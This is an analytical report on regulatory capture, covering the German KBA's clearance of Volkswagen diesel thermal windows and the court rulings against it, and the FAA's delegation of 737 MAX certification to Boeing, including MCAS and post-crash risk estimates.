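| Outdoor temperature | NOx (mg/km) | Multiple of the Euro 5 limit (180 mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 284 | 1.58 |
| 10 °C | 264 | 1.47 |
| 8 °C | 433 | 2.4 |

The KBA concluded that the software reduced exhaust gas recirculation only below 10 °C. In a test of one car at three temperatures, a drop of two degrees coincided with a 64 percent rise in NOx emissions, though the sample is small.

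### A worked example of a thermal window

The Court of Justice of the European Union described the temperature window in this Golf Plus in a press release of November 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Anerkannte Umweltvereinigungen müssen eine EG-Typgenehmigung für Fahrzeuge … anfechten können* (2022)). Above 15 °C, the engine recirculated exhaust gas at the full rate intended for the driving conditions. Between 15 and 11 °C, the rate fell gradually to 85 percent of that level, where it stayed down to −9 °C. Below −9 °C, the engine recirculated no exhaust gas. Germany's average temperature in 2018 was reportedly 10.4 °C, which falls within the 85 percent range.

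An average does not tell us how much of the year falls outside the window. For a rough estimate, suppose that the temperature follows a smooth wave over the year, 9 °C above and below a mean of 10.4 °C, and ignore the difference between day and night. The share of the year colder than a threshold T is then:

share = 1/2 + arcsin((T − 10.4) / 9) / π

For T = 15 °C the share is 0.67, so the car would spend about eight months of the year with reduced recirculation.

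The KBA and Volkswagen gave a lower threshold. They said that in the second generation of the engine, the reduction began when the sensor read 15 °C. The sensor sits in the air intake, behind a cooler, where the air is usually about 5 °C warmer than outside, so this reading corresponds to about 10 °C outdoors. The formula gives a share of 0.49 for T = 10 °C. Volkswagen also cited a study that put the average temperature during actual driving in the EU at 12 °C, and using that mean lowers the share to 0.43. Deutsche Umwelthilfe replied that an EU-wide average was the wrong measure, because large parts of the EU were well below 10 °C for more than half the year.

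These few degrees matter because the Court of Justice has ruled that a device is illegal if it has to operate for most of the year. Volkswagen fails that test under either mean if the threshold is 15 °C, but at 10 °C the result depends on whose mean temperature one uses.

### Two readings of the engine-protection exception

In its 2016 application, Volkswagen wrote that the temperature-dependent reduction served only to protect components. The company's internal guidelines referred to deposits in the recirculation system and its cooler. The KBA accepted that the engine-protection exception in Article 5(2) covered the reduction.

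The Court of Justice read the exception much more narrowly. In December 2020, in a French case about test-detecting software (C-693/18), it ruled that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Clogging and ageing do not qualify, because they are a normal part of running an engine. In July 2022 the Court applied this to thermal windows in three Austrian cases. It held that software which keeps emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres is a defeat device. Such a device is lawful only if it passes three tests:

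- It is strictly necessary to prevent an immediate risk to the engine, arising from a fault in the recirculation system and serious enough to endanger the car in use.
- No other technical solution could have averted that risk when the authority granted the approval.
- It does not have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

The second test largely closes the loophole for inferior parts, because the exception no longer applies if a better solution existed at the time. The third test applies even if the danger is real, because otherwise the exception would apply more often than the ban.

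The KBA kept its position after these rulings and argued that the Golf Plus met the new standard. It told the Schleswig court that deposits could jam the recirculation valve without warning, and that a jammed valve could overload the particulate filter with soot and in extreme cases set the car on fire. It cited an endurance test by Volkswagen in which more than ten times as much soot and residue built up without the temperature correction. It also relied on an expert report it had commissioned from Wachtmeister, the commission's former adviser. The KBA acknowledged that only a few cases of such damage had occurred, and assumed that the thermal window had prevented others. That assumption may be true, but it is hard to check, because almost any low number of fires is compatible with it.

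The parties also disagreed about whether alternatives were available. Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that NOx traps and urea-based catalysts already were when the KBA approved the car, and that Volkswagen had left them out to save money. Volkswagen replied that no other solution was tested and ready for mass production in 2008 and 2009, and that even versions of the engine with a urea-based catalyst needed a similar temperature correction. Even if the correction was needed to protect the engine, a catalyst could still have removed much of the extra NOx.

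### Deutsche Umwelthilfe's lawsuits

Deutsche Umwelthilfe objected to the Golf Plus clearance in November 2016 and sued in April 2018. The KBA rejected the objection in 2020, maintaining that an environmental group had no right to challenge the decision. By then the Schleswig court had referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 8 November 2022 that recognised environmental groups must be able to challenge a type approval that may breach the ban on defeat devices. It based this on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Before this ruling, it was doubtful whether anybody could contest a decision for being too lenient, although a manufacturer could contest one for being too strict.

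On 20 February 2023 the Schleswig court annulled the part of the Golf Plus clearance that declared the remaining defeat devices lawful, and ordered the KBA to ensure that the cars complied. The KBA had argued that its notice dealt only with removing the test-detecting software and that it had not ruled on the thermal window. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, had taken a similar view of such notices. The Schleswig court held instead that the KBA had amended the type approvals by approving every device Volkswagen had disclosed.

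In January 2024 the same court extended the result to 62 Volkswagen, Audi and Seat models, according to AFP's *German Court Rules Against VW's 'Dieselgate' Software Fix* (2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported that Volkswagen said it would appeal and saw "no threat" that its cars would have to leave the road. Bloomberg also reported that Deutsche Umwelthilfe said it had sued over cars from Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Fiat and 15 other manufacturers.

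The higher administrative court in Schleswig rejected the KBA's and Volkswagen's appeals in the Golf Plus case on 25 September 2025. It found two illegal defeat devices in the update and said the KBA must promptly require Volkswagen to make the cars comply within a reasonable period. According to dpa-AFX's *OVG: Abschalteinrichtung bei Diesel-Autos rechtswidrig* (2025), the court did not allow a further appeal, but the KBA and Volkswagen could ask the Federal Administrative Court to overturn that refusal.

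Disputes over the underlying documents continued into late 2026. Deutsche Umwelthilfe had requested the KBA's recall and clearance notices for more than 120 models, and Mercedes had sued to prevent disclosure. The Schleswig administrative court dismissed that suit on 27 November 2026, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*. The delay has helped the manufacturers. The KBA approved the first of the disputed Golf Plus models in 2008, so the oldest were about 17 years old by the 2025 judgment.

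The KBA's position has also helped manufacturers in lawsuits brought by their customers. Under a Bundesgerichtshof judgment of June 2023, a carmaker can escape liability if it made an unavoidable mistake about the law. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about this defence, and in August 2025 the Court ruled that a type approval alone does not excuse the manufacturer. Two months later a regional court in Bavaria nevertheless held that a carmaker was not negligent if the KBA had tested its cars and raised no objection (LG Passau, *Endurteil v. 21.10.2025* (2025)).

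### Penalties in the United States and Germany

American authorities obtained far more money from the Volkswagen group than German authorities did, although the group had sold far fewer of the affected cars in the United States than in Germany.

| Authority | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US federal and Californian authorities, with private plaintiffs | June 2016 | Civil settlement of up to $14.7 billion for 2.0-litre cars, mostly for buybacks and compensation |
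| US Department of Justice and other federal agencies | January 2017 | Guilty plea by Volkswagen, a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties |
| Braunschweig prosecutors | June 2018 | €1 billion from Volkswagen |
| Munich prosecutors | October 2018 | €800 million from Audi |
| Stuttgart prosecutors | May 2019 | €535 million from Porsche |
| KBA | October 2015 onwards | Recall orders, but no fine on Volkswagen |

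By April 2016 Volkswagen had agreed in principle to buy back or repair nearly 600,000 American cars, and it put the cost of the scandal for 2015 alone at €16.2 billion (McHugh and Jordans (2016), *VW to take $18 billion hit as German carmakers face recall*). The American fines and civil penalties of $4.3 billion come to roughly $7,000 per car, while the Braunschweig decision, which covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, comes to about €93 per car.

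Much of this gap comes from the law. The US Clean Air Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. Germany has no criminal liability for companies. Its prosecutors could fine Volkswagen at most €5 million for negligent supervision, and they imposed that maximum. The other €995 million of the €1 billion fine was their calculation of the company's economic benefit from the offence. The same limit would have applied to a foreign carmaker, so the low fine reflects a weakness in the law and is poor evidence of favouritism. The American figure is not a neutral benchmark either, because US authorities were punishing a foreign company.

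The gap between Germany and the United States is narrower for individuals. American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences.

It is harder to explain why the KBA did not impose a fine. EU law required member states to provide penalties for defeat devices, and in December 2016 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany and several other states for not applying theirs to Volkswagen. German owners also had no buyback programme like the American one. When members of parliament asked what claims these owners had, the government said this was for the courts to decide.

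### The government's defence and the KBA's new capacity

In its June 2016 answers, the government argued that the KBA could not vary the tests when it approved a car because mutual recognition only works if every authority tests to the same agreed standard. Like Pietsch, it saw no legal basis for preventive tests on cars already in use. It also said that suitable test methods could only be developed once Volkswagen's manipulation was known.

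The argument about mutual recognition has some merit, because a manufacturer could not rely on one set of requirements for the whole EU if each authority added its own tests. But spot checks on cars already on sale would not have interfered with this. The claim about test methods is weaker. In September 2015 the EPA advised running the cars outside the official test conditions, which does not require knowledge of any particular software. That claim also does not apply to the clearance of June 2016, when the KBA knew about the thermal window and had measured its effect.

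The KBA has since become much better equipped. According to the agency, it has had its own laboratory in Harrislee since April 2021, and it also has a test track in Leck and a software laboratory that examines engine control code. Its engineers test cars already on the market, both on the road and in modified versions of the official test cycles. They choose models based on their environmental impact, how common they are and the results of earlier tests, and they follow up complaints from consumers and foreign authorities. The KBA publishes short reports on its tests and can order restrictions if a manufacturer does not fix a fault.

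The authority has also ordered carmakers including Audi, Porsche, Opel and Mercedes to remove illegal defeat devices. These orders cost the companies money and drew attention to their cars at home and abroad, which is evidence against the idea that the authority simply protects German carmakers.

The KBA's decisions depend on how it interprets the law as well as on its equipment. In 2016, before it had a laboratory, it measured the Golf Plus at 2.4 times the limit and still cleared the car. The KBA says on its website that defeat devices are present in "basically" every vehicle and are justified under Article 5(2). The legal definition is broad enough to make the first claim plausible, but the claim that they are justified is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's narrow reading of the exception.

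## How the FAA delegated certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, after delegating most of the certification tasks to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that the FAA's certification engineers had never fully understood. On other parts of Boeing aircraft, FAA managers overruled specialists who had studied the risk closely.

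The fullest account of both problems is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they interviewed Boeing and FAA employees and received about 600,000 pages of records. Its language is often harsh, but many of its findings rest on internal emails and documents.

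### How delegation worked

Federal law (49 USC 44702(d)) allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to a qualified private person. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, because its staff is small and manufacturers know their own products best. Most aviation authorities do the same, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the crashes, with experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

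Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The ODA programme, which the FAA created in 2005 and had fully in place four years later, let companies make these appointments. For the 737 MAX it worked as follows:

1. The FAA authorised Boeing as an organisation. Boeing then appointed about 1,500 of its employees as authorized representatives, with little FAA involvement. It paid their salaries and supervised them.
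2. Boeing and the FAA agreed on certification plans for the different parts of the project. The FAA decided which to keep and which to delegate. The programme's purpose was to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and leave the FAA free to review safety-critical or novel ones.
3. Boeing's engineers did the analyses and tests. For a delegated item, an authorized representative decided on the FAA's behalf whether the design complied with the rules. For an item the FAA had kept, an FAA engineer decided.
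4. The FAA audited Boeing's unit, reviewed the representatives' work with most attention to the greatest risks, and issued the certificate.

The second step depends on what the manufacturer tells the FAA early in the project. FAA engineers are unlikely to keep a novel feature for their own review if the company has described it as familiar.

The audits in the fourth step were weak. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA oversight of such units often caught paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that audits months or years after an approval would rarely catch an unsafe design. The unions had an interest in keeping the work inside the FAA, but the inspector general's finding supports their warning.

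Representatives also had little direct contact with the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers passed information between the two, partly to limit the number of questions reaching FAA specialists. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a representative with a problem first had to try to solve it within Boeing's unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed representatives to call the FAA directly only to clarify an established method of showing compliance, and they then had to summarize the call for the unit.

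The FAA can dismiss a representative who does the job badly, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns about an engineer and its refusal to renew his appointment. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to expect to lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

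### How much the FAA delegated and who was left to check

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32 percent, according to the inspector general's figures, which the House committee cites. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

Other reviews give slightly different figures for the share of certification plans that the FAA initially delegated to Boeing. The Special Committee on the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), counted 35 of 93, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the share at about 40 percent. None of these counts measures how much of the important work Boeing did, because one plan may matter far more than another.

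A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary said the FAA delegated more work to Boeing as it gained confidence in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. That is a reasonable basis for delegating if the FAA knows the design. But the FAA understood MCAS poorly, and the items it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS.

Delegating a high share of certification work was normal in the industry. FAA data for 2018 show that four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did find it seemingly unusual that the FAA let Boeing's unit accept certification plans on the agency's behalf, but it had not examined other companies' units exhaustively.

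The FAA supervised Boeing through the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle. The office had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There were more than 60 authorized representatives for every FAA engineer. The inspector general's staff count was slightly lower, at 42, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the work. Its engineers had to oversee Boeing's unit and also certify the items the FAA had not delegated.

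Any delegation programme has a large imbalance by design, and not all 1,500 representatives worked on the 737 MAX. Still, the review's members concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists involved. A shortage can explain why the FAA delegated so much, but not why it delegated MCAS, since an office with few engineers has more reason to save them for new safety-critical software.

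### MCAS and what the FAA knew

In 2011 Airbus was about to take sales from Boeing with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits so low that the new engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further, which could lead to a stall. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, although the response must be smooth under FAA rules.

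Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

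In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a flight simulator. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot responds within four seconds. The pilot found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents. A safety assessment has to cover slow pilots, even though one slow response does not show how a typical pilot would react. Boeing had learned how dangerous a delay could be four years before certification.

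Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reported that Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but emphasised the larger engines and other changes. In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, if they stressed that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS internally but to present it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. They wanted to describe it to EASA in the same way. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

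Describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system was technically defensible, and the FAA's 2020 review treated it the same way. Boeing also told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and described it as new. The FAA therefore knew that MCAS existed. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents would not have shown FAA staff which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. According to the inspector general, the FAA did not examine MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

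Boeing had a financial reason to avoid attention. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. Under a December 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million with this customer alone, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

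Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns. To meet the FAA's stall requirements, it then extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Two senior managers approved the change on 30 March 2016. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had gone badly. If so, Boeing's own management understood the system little better than the FAA did.

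Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that the software operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, and pilots who relied on the manual had no way of learning that MCAS existed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. It found that three FAA offices had very different knowledge of the change:

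| FAA office | Role | Knowledge of the redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements | None, although it approved the removal of MCAS from the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Certified the aircraft and supervised Boeing's unit | None, because Boeing did not notify it or update the certification plans |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | Knew of the change through the tests, but did not tell the other offices |

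Courthouse News, citing the inspector general's timeline, also reported that government staff involved in flight testing heard about the changes but certification engineers did not. Boeing should have updated its plans, but the FAA was partly to blame because one conversation between two of its offices could have revealed the problem.

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot's adjustments on a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted them. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing decided that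 the behaviour did not violate any real requirement and made minor adjustments. None of these exchanges reached the FAA. MCAS later activated repeatedly on the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, pushing the nose down more than 20 times.

After redesigning MCAS to work at low speeds as well, Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. The preliminary safety assessment it gave the FAA did not describe the extension to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment.

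The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It thought specialists who knew the details would have asked for a separate paper on this use of the stabiliser, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls. That is plausible, although the FAA's flight-test staff knew the redesign had made MCAS stronger and did not raise the alarm. To recognise the danger, they probably also needed to know that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

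Information also failed to reach the FAA after certification. In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert was part of the approved design but was not safety-critical. An authorized representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and nobody told the FAA. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash.

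### Pressure on authorized representatives

The House committee acknowledged that FAA regulations did not specifically require the representatives to pass on concerns, and that their silence in some of the cases it criticised violated neither regulations nor guidance. The rules were therefore partly at fault, since a representative could check each formal requirement correctly and still leave the FAA unaware of a danger.

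The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. FAA procedures require a company to let its representatives work without "undue pressure" from the rest of the organisation. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported such pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee says in one place that the 39 percent experienced undue pressure and in another that they perceived potential pressure, which is a weaker claim. The survey is still strong evidence, because Boeing conducted it before either crash and a whistleblower later gave it to the committee. Teal and the programme's former general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, said they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

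The FAA had known about conflicts of interest in Boeing's unit since at least 2015. In December of that year it settled two civil enforcement cases and 11 other investigations against Boeing, some of which found that representatives were promoting the company's interests. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for Boeing. The payment was too small to matter much financially to a company that had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015.

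In November 2018, shortly after the first crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA opened a formal action over undue pressure. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected its reply. The FAA opened two more investigations into possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

These actions show that the FAA was willing to challenge Boeing, but its enforcement had generally become milder. In 2015 it began to rely more on counselling and training and less on fines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. The new policy covered the whole industry, so the decline alone does not show that the FAA was favouring Boeing.

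### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

Most of the specialists who might have objected to MCAS did not know enough about it to do so. In three other cases, FAA engineers identified a risk in a Boeing design, and their managers approved the design or let Boeing decide.

The earliest case concerned the lithium batteries of the 787 Dreamliner, which the FAA certified in 2011. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House committee that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which considered the batteries safe without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft produced fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the model. It then required a steel container vented to the outside.

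#### The 737 MAX rudder cable

If an engine breaks apart, its fragments can cut through other parts of the aircraft. In 1989 fragments from a DC-10's tail engine severed the hydraulic lines that powered its control surfaces, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. FAA rules require manufacturers to take design precautions that "minimize" this hazard. On the 737, fragments could damage the cable that controls the rudder. The FAA accepted this design on the previous generation of the aircraft, but warned in 1997 that it would review its position if the 737 got new engines or more thrust.

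Although the 737 MAX had new engines, FAA managers in 2016 offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. Under the agency's dispute procedure, a four-member oversight board, which included Collins, set up a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' method did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and the board agreed. The manager responsible replied that the deciding authority had considered the board's recommendations and that the certification had followed all rules and procedures.

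At least 18 FAA officials had recommended against this outcome, including 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. The House committee accepted that managers may overrule specialists, but called it extraordinarily unusual to overrule so many without a persuasive answer to their concerns. The word "minimize" leaves room for judgement, and neither 737 MAX crash involved the rudder cable, so the crashes do not show who was right. A lack of staff cannot explain the decision, because the FAA had enough people to study the problem and rejected their conclusion.

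#### The 787's lightning protection

More than half of the 787 is made of carbon-fibre composites, which do not conduct electricity well. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike and reduce the risk of igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 it decided the foil was unnecessary. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it had the FAA's approval.

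On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing oversight office rejected the change because its experts thought it increased the risk of a fuel tank fire. Boeing appealed, and on 1 March FAA management reversed the decision. In June an FAA employee objected in a memo that managers were delegating the related safety assessment to Boeing because the FAA could not "support the airplane delivery schedule".

Another FAA official told committee staff that Boeing was gaming the system by building the wings first and then pointing to the money it would lose if the FAA refused. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building them early because, he said, Boeing had carried the financial risk and could not deliver an aircraft without approval. Boeing did wait for approval before delivering the aircraft. But managers are under more pressure to approve a design when they know a refusal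 will cost the company 40 sets of wings than when they see the design before anything is built.

#### The FAA's own survey

Many FAA employees thought that industry pressure affected safety decisions. Between October 2019 and February 2020 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, invited all 7,147 of the FAA's aviation safety staff to take a survey, and 1,814 (25 percent) responded. It also held 25 focus groups and interviewed 17 executives and union leaders.

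- 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said external pressure got in the way of safety decisions.
- 54 percent in that service, and 43 percent of all respondents, thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately.
- 49 percent of all respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns.
- 71 percent said their immediate manager supported safety, and 69 percent felt comfortable reporting a concern.

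Dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to respond, and the survey took place after both crashes, when criticism of the FAA was widespread. The 43 percent who objected to the FAA's use of delegation were about 780 people, or 11 percent of everyone invited. The contrast between immediate managers and senior leaders is still informative. Respondents mostly trusted their immediate managers, but many believed that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. This fits the rudder cable case, in which several managers sided with the engineers before someone more senior overruled them.

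### What the official reviews concluded

The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. The special committee, by contrast, found the certification system effective, set out the benefits of delegation, and credited the FAA with helping to create the safest aviation system in the world. The FAA had repeatedly pointed to American aviation's safety record, which included only one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018. But that record was built mostly on older designs, so it is weak evidence of how well the FAA had examined the 737 MAX.

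The two reviews also had different purposes. The special committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its task was not to find fault. Its members had decades of experience in the industry, and many of the people they interviewed worked for the FAA, Boeing or trade associations, so the committee was more likely to miss misconduct. The House staff set out to investigate failures and help Congress change the law, which made them more likely to interpret ambiguous emails in the worst way.

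They disagreed most clearly about the amended type certificate, which let the FAA concentrate on what had changed since the previous 737. The special committee asked a wide range of experts whether a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and all of them said no. An exception the FAA granted makes their answer doubtful. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave it out of the 737 MAX on grounds of cost and practicality, under a rule for changes to existing designs. The House committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

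The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a position between the two, finding that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe as long as the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The FAA had chartered the review and supplied some of its members, but most of the participating authorities were foreign, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as American party politics.

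The inspector general reached a similar conclusion. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao requested the audit on 19 March 2019, nine days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The inspector general's office first produced a detailed history of the certification. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the later audit found the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weak guidance and poor communication had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The audit also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing's unit and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

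Republicans differed in how harshly they judged the FAA. The senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation panel said in a statement carried by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process, but that both it and Boeing had to re-evaluate their assumptions. Senate Commerce Committee staff working for the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, wrote that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

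The reviews differ in tone but agree on several points. None called for an end to delegation. The House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the inspector general all found that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS and that poor communication was partly responsible. The special committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review both wanted the FAA to examine how a change affects the rest of the aircraft and how successive changes add up. The inspector general found that the FAA followed its process, which is compatible with the House committee's criticism because Boeing could withhold important information under that process without breaking a rule.

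Whether Boeing had captured the FAA is harder to settle. The rudder cable and lightning decisions support the charge, since FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. But the House committee investigated only Boeing's unit. Its evidence shows that the FAA was too lenient towards Boeing by the standards of the agency's own specialists, but not whether the FAA would have treated a smaller or foreign company more strictly.

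## How home and foreign regulators judged the same product

By the evening of 12 March 2019, China and the EU had grounded the 737 MAX, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. Since all three were judging the same aircraft, they must have disagreed because of differences in their information, staff, legal powers or willingness to act against Boeing.

Comparing home and foreign regulators' decisions on the same product is the best available test of whether the home regulator was lenient. A mild decision may only mean that the case was hard, and a second competent authority's decision shows whether others found it equally hard. But a foreign authority has its own incentives and often knows less about the product, so its decision carries more weight if regulators in countries without a manufacturer of their own agree with it.

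### The FAA's risk analysis after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own. By then the agency had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, as FAA Administrator Steve Dickson later confirmed in writing to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

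FAA staff in Seattle then estimated how many more crashes to expect if pilots had the directive but MCAS stayed as it was. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), and a review board considered the result on 11 December. They made these assumptions:

- The fleet would number 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives its expected life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.
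- One pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated wrongly.
- A crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The estimate for the 737 MAX was 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. That is about 190 deaths per crash, and one crash every two years if the fleet lasts 30 years. The FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive when the predicted number of fatal crashes exceeds 0.02, and this estimate was 770 times that threshold. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

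However, the FAA was not proposing to leave MCAS alone for 30 years. It expected a fix by July 2019, so the relevant number is the risk over about seven months. A rough estimate is possible if every aircraft flies for 30 years and the risk is the same in each year. The whole fleet would then fly 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years. An average of 350 aircraft flying for seven months comes to about 200 aircraft-years, which gives

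15.4 × 200 / 144,000 ≈ 0.02 expected crashes.

Under its own assumptions, the FAA therefore accepted about a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix. That is a high risk for a new airliner, but it makes the decision easier to understand than the figure of 15 crashes does.

The estimate depends heavily on how often pilots respond wrongly. If one in 100 does and 15.4 aircraft crash, MCAS must activate wrongly about 1,540 times over the life of the fleet, or roughly once a week. The table shows how the estimate changes if more pilots fail and everything else stays the same.

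| Share of pilots who respond wrongly | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 20% |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that to estimate pilot error for a different analysis, he asked several FAA pilots, got very different answers and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. Boeing's 2012 simulator test suggested a higher figure, but the FAA apparently never heard about the test.

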